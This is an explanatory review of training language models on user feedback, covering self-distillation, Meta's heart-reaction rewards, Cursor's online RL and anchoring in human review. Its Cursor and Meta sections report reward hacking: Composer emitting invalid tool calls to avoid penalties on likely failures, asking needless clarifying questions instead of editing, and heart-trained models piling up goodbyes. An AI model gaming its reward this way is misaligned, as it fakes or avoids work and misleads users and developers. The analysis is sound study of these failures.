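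Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person. In one test, a model was trained on 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. A judge given this preference then chose the trained model's summaries over the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference was reversed, the model adapted to the new one. This adaptability is also a risk, because the method cannot distinguish a user who wants a clearer email from one who is gradually steering the model towards unsafe answers.

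### Rewriting the answer for a particular user

Jin and colleagues at Meta developed a different approach, called reinforcement learning from human interaction. In one version, the model uses the user's next message to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training input also contains a persona, which is a short summary of that user's preferences that a language model wrote from earlier conversations. This lets the model learn that one user likes statistics and another doesn't, instead of averaging their preferences.

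The second version is for the many requests where the user writes nothing useful after the answer. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the user's persona, and the best and worst form a preference pair. The feedback is indirect because it reaches the model only through the persona.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept the users' messages and had Llama generate new answers to fit around them. A complaint in the training data was therefore originally about a different answer, and may not have been true of the one it now followed.

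In the main test, OpenAI's o3 model read a real user's earlier conversations and judged which of two answers that user would prefer. Llama's answers beat ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites. Much of this gain didn't depend on the feedback. When the model answered again with no access to its earlier answer or the user's message, and trained on the results, it reached 46.3%. So the message accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points. On two standard benchmarks, which don't involve a particular user, the message added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval (35.2% against 34.7%) and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard (51.2 against 50.0).

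That pattern makes sense if much of what users write concerns their own situation. Ten participants also preferred the rewrite-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the version trained without users' messages. In a separate test on reasoning problems, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that test were simulated, and their comments came from a dataset in which people had marked the wrong steps in mathematical solutions, so the comments were probably far more accurate than ordinary chat messages.

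Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10, but filtering the data helped much more. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this step, the gain on the test with real users' histories was 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

Self-distillation, by contrast, still produced small gains on three of five benchmarks when the team used unselected conversations. One likely reason is that an irrelevant message hardly changes the token probabilities, whereas rewriting turns every message into a training pair, even when the rewrite is no better. The two methods started from different models and used mostly different tests, so their scores don't show which is better overall.

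### The dispute over noise

Jin and colleagues used a reward model to filter users' messages, so it is unclear whether the messages are useful at all or whether most of the benefit comes from the reward model. Liu and colleagues tested this on requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request twice, once from scratch and once with the original answer and the complaint provided.

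A reward model then compared the two answers. Given only the original request, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of the time, still slightly less than half.

The team next fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights on such answers. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat requests:

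| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

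The version trained with the complaints scored best on the short questions but worst of the three trained versions on the long ones. With requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints again helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and both models did worse on WildBench than with answers from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when the user has already said exactly what they want.

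In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that users' messages are much more useful than such results imply, and blamed the way researchers measure the improvement. Besides the planted errors described earlier, their study used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The team first had a model remove complaints that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the recipe. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained.

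The same large and small models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision resolved the issue. The complaint raised the share resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

When the team showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the two revisions side by side, but not the complaint, it still preferred the one written without feedback in 55.4% of the large model's pairs. It preferred the other revision in 32.5%, and the rest were ties. The team then looked only at cases where a model had resolved the issue with the complaint and failed without it. Gemini picked the successful revision in 34% of the large model's 215 such cases and 54% of the small model's 274.

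Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this happens because a model that revises an answer without guidance tends to polish the style, which the judge rewards. In the planted-error data, feedback shifted the changes towards content, such as facts and logic. This would help explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model scored the answers written from scratch highly, and it fits what Shi and colleagues saw when GPT-4 judged without a checklist.

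But the results on real conversations are weaker evidence than they look. The judge saw the user's complaint and checked whether the revision addressed it, so a model that had also read the complaint had an advantage. If a user wrongly insists on a three-day deadline, a revision that changes the correct deadline to three days could count as a success. The filter for complaints that apply to everyone should remove some of these cases, but it is a language model, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. When a user writes only "that's wrong", the judge has no correct answer to check the revision against.

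The team also compared the judge's decisions with a person's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on planted errors, where the right answer was known, but 0.24 on 63 real cases. If the person and the judge each called 70% of the revisions successful, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 68% of the time. Such low agreement makes the figures of 70% and 89% unreliable. It also weakens the claim that judges overlook repairs in real conversations, because the team used the same unreliable decisions to identify the 215 cases in which the revision with feedback should have won. In some of those cases, the judge comparing the two revisions may have been right not to choose it.

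The team tried having annotators compare revisions, but the task was too difficult because the answers were long and the subjects varied. The annotators who checked whether issues had been resolved also said they couldn't be sure the revisions were free of new mistakes. A smaller problem is that the paper gives two sets of figures for the small model on planted errors. Its text reports a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%, while its tables report a rise from 49.2% to 80.8%, although the feedback helps by a similar amount in both.

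Nobody trained a model in this study, which is its most important limit. It gives good evidence, mainly from the planted errors, that a message about an answer can help a model repair that answer, and that AI judges can miss the repair. Liu and colleagues instead tested whether training on many such repairs improves answers to new requests. Their mixed results still hold for the two older models and the simple fine-tuning they used. A judge that misses repairs could hide some of the benefit, but that doesn't easily explain why Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 when the same requests came with answers based on complaints.

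Tests that don't rely on an AI judge's preferences would help resolve this, and the self-distillation study included two. A program checks the answers in IFEval, and the questions in MMLU-Pro have fixed answers. Training on users' messages raised the four models' IFEval scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points and changed their MMLU-Pro scores by −0.1 to +0.8 points.

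## Reactions, clicks and kept edits in products

Most people who get a useful answer don't comment on it. A shop worker, for example, might copy a refund email into her mail program and close the window. A product can still record what users do, such as tapping a heart, accepting a suggestion or deleting it a minute later. Nobody has to interpret written comments, but the developer has to decide which actions count as approval and what it means when a user does nothing.

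### Turning behaviour into a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal to train Meta AI, Meta's chat assistant. It had to be common enough to collect in bulk, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link with satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often, so hearts could predict who stays even if the answers that earn them don't cause anyone to stay.

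The product must then connect each action to the output that caused it. This is easy for a heart, which is attached to a message, but harder when the action comes later and somewhere else. Companies running recommendation systems faced this problem before chatbots were common. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gives every request a unique key. One stream of records contains the model's inputs, another contains users' actions, and a program matches the two by key. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the program moves old records from memory to disk and looks them up there when a late action arrives.

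Developers have to decide how long to wait for a user's response before recording that there was none. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One feedback signal was whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes. A user who came back after a 15-minute phone call would count as having left. A longer wait would avoid this error but delay training. *Online Matching* (2023), on a video recommendation system, notes that the expected loss from poor choices grows with the delay in feedback.

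Users rarely react to messages, and only about 0.1% of Meta AI's receive a heart. Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so the zeros include good answers whose readers didn't react. Because hearts are so rare, a model could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the usual rate would take about 100 million messages.

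Changing the proportions makes the predicted probabilities too high. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in the product and 1 to 9 in the dataset, about 111 times higher. If $q$ is the prediction of a model trained on the dataset, the probability $p$ in the product follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log 111$$

so a prediction of 50% really means about 0.9%. Liu and colleagues apply a correction of this kind at ByteDance. It matters when a developer wants to forecast how many users will react, but it doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

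Such corrections don't help when the action itself is ambiguous. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for designers of AI products, warns that people may interact with something because they are curious about it or trying to dismiss it. Chat assistants also often give people little to click on. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) investigates mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes for clicks. The PAIR guide tells companies to ask permission before they record behaviour and to let people opt out, which is more important with signals like these.

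### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion weights to predict whether an answer would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On 5,000 later conversations it had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it would score a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. Users react to single answers, so the data contained no pairs to compare. In a separate test on public data, training on unpaired labels lowered accuracy at ranking two answers to the same request by only about 3%.

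The team also scored ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 requests. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in an A/B test. This strongly supports using the scores to choose which version to release. However, none of the ten had been directly trained to get hearts, so the correlation can't show whether the scores remain reliable once a model is trained to raise them.

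To find out, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training for all three used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3, both based on paid raters' judgements. The versions differed in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each request, the model wrote four answers, and the team trained it on the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million requests for each.

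| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with one version (a gain of 9.7%) and to 1,280 with the other (28%). The 95% confidence intervals for these gains are 0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent even though the team assigned whole users to versions and one user can leave many hearts. A wider interval would likely still exclude zero for the 28% gain, but might not for the 9.7% gain.

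Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that raters would prefer the answers of the version without hearts about 52% and 56% of the time. Safety violations on requests written to provoke them rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, and filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias. The paper's claim that its method maintained helpfulness and safety is generous even for the smaller weight.

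People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" more common. In one example, the assistant replied to a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. In another, the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

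Han and colleagues count this as visible exploitation of the reward only in the version with the larger weight. But both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. If the shop worker's request is unclear, the model may give her a warm farewell instead of asking which order she means.

Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A user who gives a heart may know the answer is right, but the training didn't seem to capture that knowledge.

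### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

A programmer's reaction to a suggested edit is closer to the work itself. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor itself reported all the results below for its products, in posts that give no sample sizes or margins of error.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted the model to suggest something only if it had a good enough chance of being accepted. One way is to train a second model to filter out unpromising suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot appears to have done in 2022. Cursor instead put the decision into the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for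 showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 25%. A company that found interruptions more harmful could set the threshold at 40% by changing the two rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. The reward Cursor really uses also considers how large a suggestion is and whether it leads to others.

To raise the average reward $J$, the training method estimates how it would change with the model's weights $\theta$:

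$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. The update makes each action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. The notation $a \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the actions must come from the current model, but after one update, the existing records describe the choices of a slightly different model.

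A developer can partly correct for this by weighting each record by how many times as likely the new model is as the old one to take the same action. This requires the old model's probability, which production systems log with the action, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But if the old model made a suggestion 1% of the time and the new one would make it 20% of the time, each acceptance counts 20 times, so a few chance acceptances can dominate the update. If the old model never made the suggestion, the log has no records of it to reweight.

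Cursor responds to this problem by releasing each new version quickly and collecting fresh reactions to it. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next update. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, which implies that the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. As with GitHub's later releases, programmers benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

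The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much code the tool supplies. *Mellum* (2025), a paper on a code-completion model from the software company JetBrains, therefore reports both the acceptance rate and the share of code in the editor that programmers wrote using completion.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes than Tab and also runs commands. Its users rarely judge each step, so Cursor has to look at what happens afterwards. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures Cursor uses in A/B tests. The keep rate is the share of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the code after fixed periods. The other measure uses a language model to infer from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. Moving on to a new feature suggests that they were, while pasting in an error report suggests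 the opposite.

Each round of Composer's training starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version, partly on tasks taken from its own engineers' work, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle can take as little as five hours. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the reward is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data, even when all the data comes from the current version. They expect data from earlier versions to make training even harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

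An A/B test by Nie and colleagues supports using recent data, though not five-hour cycles specifically. They trained the same starting model once on conversations from the latest version and once on conversations from earlier ones. Compared with the earlier conversations, the recent ones raised use per active user by 10.6% and the average share of days on which people used the chatbots by 1.6%. The conversations supplied only the requests, and a reward model judged the new answers, so the test measures the value of recent requests more than that of recent reactions.

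In an A/B test for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes and 10% of users had been dissatisfied before, about 9.7% would be afterwards. That difference is small for one user but could be worth a lot to a company that can repeat the process several times a day. The post doesn't report whether the gains continued to add up.

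### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's training also rewarded behaviour that Cursor didn't want. To read a file or run a command, the agent writes a tool call, which has to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call in effect earns 0, so training makes the attempt less likely but doesn't discourage the broken call. Tab deliberately gave a reward of 0 for doing nothing, because making no suggestion is often the best choice, but in Composer the same reward made giving up score better than trying when the agent was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken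 calls as negative examples.

The other exploit was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so Composer could avoid being penalised for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. It began to do this even where it should have edited. Some of the questions would have been useful, so penalising all of them would have been a mistake. But nothing in the reward penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

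Training on hearts had the opposite effect on questions. Neither result is strong evidence of how many questions users want, because both depend on which moments each company happened to reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people trying to get their work done won't tolerate them for long. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it must improve the model. But that condition is hard to meet. Meta's users were also real, and they gave 28% more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. Cursor found its problem with clarifying questions by watching the share of responses with edits, not the reward itself.

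Speed also can't fix a signal that is attributed to the wrong step. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one task, so a single mistake barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a method close to self-distillation, but instead of a user's complaint it inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. Users' reactions also come late, currently within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer because people would judge a finished result.

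### What the tests left unmeasured

Meta measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, while Cursor measured whether they kept an edit and whether they complained soon afterwards. Cursor's measures probably reflect usefulness better, since a programmer who runs faulty code will often have to change it. But users may also keep code they haven't read, and a frustrated user may leave without complaining.

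Neither company reported whether people got more done, whether the code had fewer faults months later, or whether users of the newly trained versions stayed longer. Meta had the data to check whether users stayed longer, but published only the correlation between staying and hearts. If that correlation were entirely causal and applied to hearts per message, raising the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The number of hearts isn't evidence of a real benefit, though one might still exist, for example if better answers please many people who never tap a heart.

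The live tests also measured much the same behaviour that training had rewarded. The same weakness let OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update through. Users also change their habits when a model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people ask depends on the answers they have already received, so two groups in an A/B test may gradually start sending different requests. A short test can overstate a gain that comes from novelty, or miss an improvement that users haven't discovered yet. Discarding the first few days of data doesn't necessarily help and can amplify the effects of users adapting.

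### Clicks, characters and shopping

The strongest experiment of this kind is *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to rewrite advertisers' texts, using clicks as the reward. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so the team could pair texts that differed only in wording. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict click rate directly. Pairing texts this way avoids much of the problem with heart reactions, where a high score may reflect the mood of the conversation more than the answer.

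In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model trained to imitate good examples, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The team randomised by advertiser and analysed the results the same way. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, which suggests that they liked what the model wrote. The team would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare and made the signal too noisy. The test can't show whether the extra clicks led to extra sales, or whether the people who clicked were glad they did.

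In their 2026 report on Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues were more cautious about reactions than Han and colleagues. They tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs and continued conversation, but decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an earlier clarifying question, so the model that predicted thumbs scored long answers above questions. Users also gave thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, amid thanks and flattery. Reactions were more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a model could predict them well by recognising the kind of conversation, such as a romantic role-play, without judging the reply. A poor last reply also scored higher when earlier turns had gone well.

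The team therefore used paid annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose answers for fine-tuning. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight releases increased use. The exception was version 12, with which use per active user fell by 2.9%. A reward model for user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, while one for internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation. These tests measured how much people used the chatbots, which a company may want to increase whether or not it benefits users.

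At Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, a system suggests searches to people on the homepage and learns from their clicks. According to *AIGQ* (2026), updating the system daily raised the click rate in a ten-day A/B test. In a separate thirty-day test, the new system increased orders by 10.31% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.73%. Orders and return visits are more useful measures than clicks, but the longer test compared the whole system with the one it replaced, so learning from users may account for only part of the gains.

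## Feedback given while people and AI work together

Correcting a draft takes much more of a user's working time than tapping a heart icon, but a correction made during joint work fixes the current result and can also improve later ones.

Suppose the assistant leaves the order number out of a refund email. One customer in ten writes back to ask for it, and each reply takes the shop worker five minutes, so the omission costs her half a minute per email on average. Adding the number takes a minute. For this one email, the correction isn't worth making. But if it also prevents the same omission in fifty later emails, it saves another 25 minutes. In general, a correction is worth making when

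$$b + p\,n\,b > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit of fixing the error once, $n$ is the number of later documents that would contain it, $p$ is the chance that training on the correction prevents it there, and $c$ is the cost of correcting. With these numbers, $p$ only has to be above 2%.

The worker may still leave the email as it is, because her colleagues may send most of the fifty later emails and she can't know $p$. Small amounts of extra effort also seem to put people off. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right number for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

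### When a person adds something

A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when together they do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing errors:

$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

A worker may do better with an AI assistant than without one, but if the assistant would have done better still on its own, her involvement made the result worse.

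People working with an AI can do better or worse than the AI alone, as two of the three tasks in one experiment show. In classifying bird images, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on about 95% of the bird images and 88% of the reviews. That left room for a gain on the reviews, but people would have had to know when to trust the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging whose answer to use.

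Their review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used AI that wasn't generative. It measured performance gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how much performance varies. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Pairs beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The overall shortfall may not have been stable over time, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no clear effect in either direction for the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

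Newer AI hasn't removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the only 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. Pairs did better when they split the work into separate parts, though the studies that did this may have differed in other ways. The team hand-checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents' mistakes could have affected these figures.

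Some pairs of people and AI still do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's advice did about 10% better than the better of the model alone and people without its advice. All three had recommendations from a conventional optimisation method. It also helps if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an increase of 0.1 in this separation was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better of the person and the AI.

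These studies measured the immediate result, not the value of the feedback. The shop worker might write worse emails than the assistant on average but be the only one who knows the refund deadline. Her edits would then include one valuable correction and several changes that make the emails worse, and training on all of them could do more harm than good.

### Anchoring on the draft

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. This effect, called anchoring, can make human feedback simply repeat the model's answer.

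In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, for example by the reasons speakers gave for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three chose. These majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when annotators worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. With suggestions, the number of quotes labelled as being about basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 out of 200.

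GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators any time, although those who saw them also had an extra question to answer. GPT-4's labels scored much higher when compared with labels from people who had seen its text suggestions (0.79, where 1 is perfect) than with labels from unassisted annotators (0.47). A company that tested its model against the assisted labels would see a much higher score without having changed the model. The labels required interpretation and the annotators weren't specialists, so anchoring may be weaker when experts answer factual questions.

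A short review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Recording that first decision also lets a developer measure how often the AI's advice does harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathology, describes measuring automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, by how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

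*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports how 51 people judged medical images before and after seeing an AI's output. By the dataset's original labels, seeing the output corrected 184 decisions and made 59 correct ones wrong. By a standard from independent radiologists, which covered only the 27 unambiguous images, it corrected 61 and made 40 wrong. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points by the original labels and 1.5 by the radiologists' standard. Leaving out the ambiguous images may explain part of the difference, but the gap still suggests that developers shouldn't judge AI assistance only by a dataset's existing labels.

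The AI's answer can still be useful after a person has given a blind first opinion. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts by attributes of the speaker and saw a model's labels only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed cases where people and models disagreed. In those cases, the labels people had given were usually right, but for most attributes people had missed a large share of the labels that applied, often around half. The model's answers helped to find these omissions. However, the person has to do the whole job before getting any help, so a company might ask for blind opinions only on a sample.

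### Reviewing only what the system shows

A draft also draws people's attention to what it contains and away from what the model left out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts marked up medical terms in text. Those without suggestions found a median of 64% of the compound terms, while those with suggestions found 31%. Everyone without suggestions tagged "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. When the suggestions were right, people chose a label about 30% faster.

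The gap is wider if people review only the cases that a model flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI that missed about 22 cases for every false alarm when labeling a set of job postings. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final analysis (interval 58% to 99%), and a reviewer who checked only the flagged postings would have found none of them.

A model that decides which of its outputs people see also decides which corrections it can learn from. Suppose the shop sends an email without review whenever the assistant is confident. If the assistant is confident that refunds take three days, no worker ever sees the mistake, and its confidence never falls. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends checking a random sample of the hidden cases, at a known rate that doesn't depend on the model's own scores.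 If people check each email with probability $a$, the chance that an error in $n$ emails escapes every check is

$$(1-a)^n$$

If a company checks a random 2% of its emails, the chance of missing an error entirely is about 36% if it appears in 50 emails and about 2% if it appears in 200. Knowing the rate also lets the company estimate how common the error is, because each email found with the error represents about fifty sent with it.

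People who check emails at random spend most of their effort on ones that are fine. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tested rules that use the AI's stated confidence to choose which labels a person should verify. On several labelling tasks, the most efficient rule often saved nearly as much effort as possible. It would probably be sensible for a company to spend most of its checking time on uncertain cases and the rest on random ones, to find errors the AI made with high confidence.

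### Checking less as the system improves

Suppose the worker finds it worthwhile to check drafts only if more than 10% of them contain an error. When she checks, she catches every error. With a model that is wrong 12% of the time, she checks everything and no mistakes reach customers. The shop then installs a better model, which is wrong 8% of the time. She stops checking, and 8% of customers get a faulty email. The developer loses too, because it used to get 12 corrections per 100 drafts and now gets none.

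Her decision may be reasonable for the emails in front of her if each check takes more time than it saves, but it doesn't account for the value her corrections would have for later emails.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a fuller version of this model and tests it on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on each application than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, followed its advice more often, and judged the applicants less accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only when the measure included the recruiters' confidence, not when it counted only right and wrong decisions. On average, recruiters still did better with AI than without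 it. A better model may therefore improve the joult result by less than its own accuracy suggests, though this doesn't mean companies should install worse ones.

Repetition also makes people less attentive. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic was using these results to argue for automatic checks.

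Better models also make errors rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested a remedy on a platform that mixes images with known answers into people's work and tells them how they did. When those images included a balanced mix of positive and negative cases, people missed fewer rare cases in the rest of their work but raised more false alarms. A shop could add drafts with known errors to the worker's queue in the same way, as long as it made sure none reached a customer.

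Researchers disagree about how much this matters for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while most of the nine used people with little stake in the answer or gave them tasks they wouldn't normally do. Dell'Acqua's results are evidence that it does matter, since the recruiters were professionals paid to do a familiar task.

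### A customer-support loop at Airbnb

The most detailed account of feedback collected during ordinary work is Airbnb's *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that helps support staff answer customers. One model searches about ten thousand documents, such as policies and past cases, for 75 that might be relevant. A second picks the best eight, and a third writes a reply from them.

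Forty staff members used the system on more than 5,000 real cases. They saw two suggested replies in random order, said which was better and by how much, and recorded whether they would use it and why. They then marked which documents were relevant and added any that were missing. Adding missing documents helps counter selective review, because the feedback then covers what the system failed to show.

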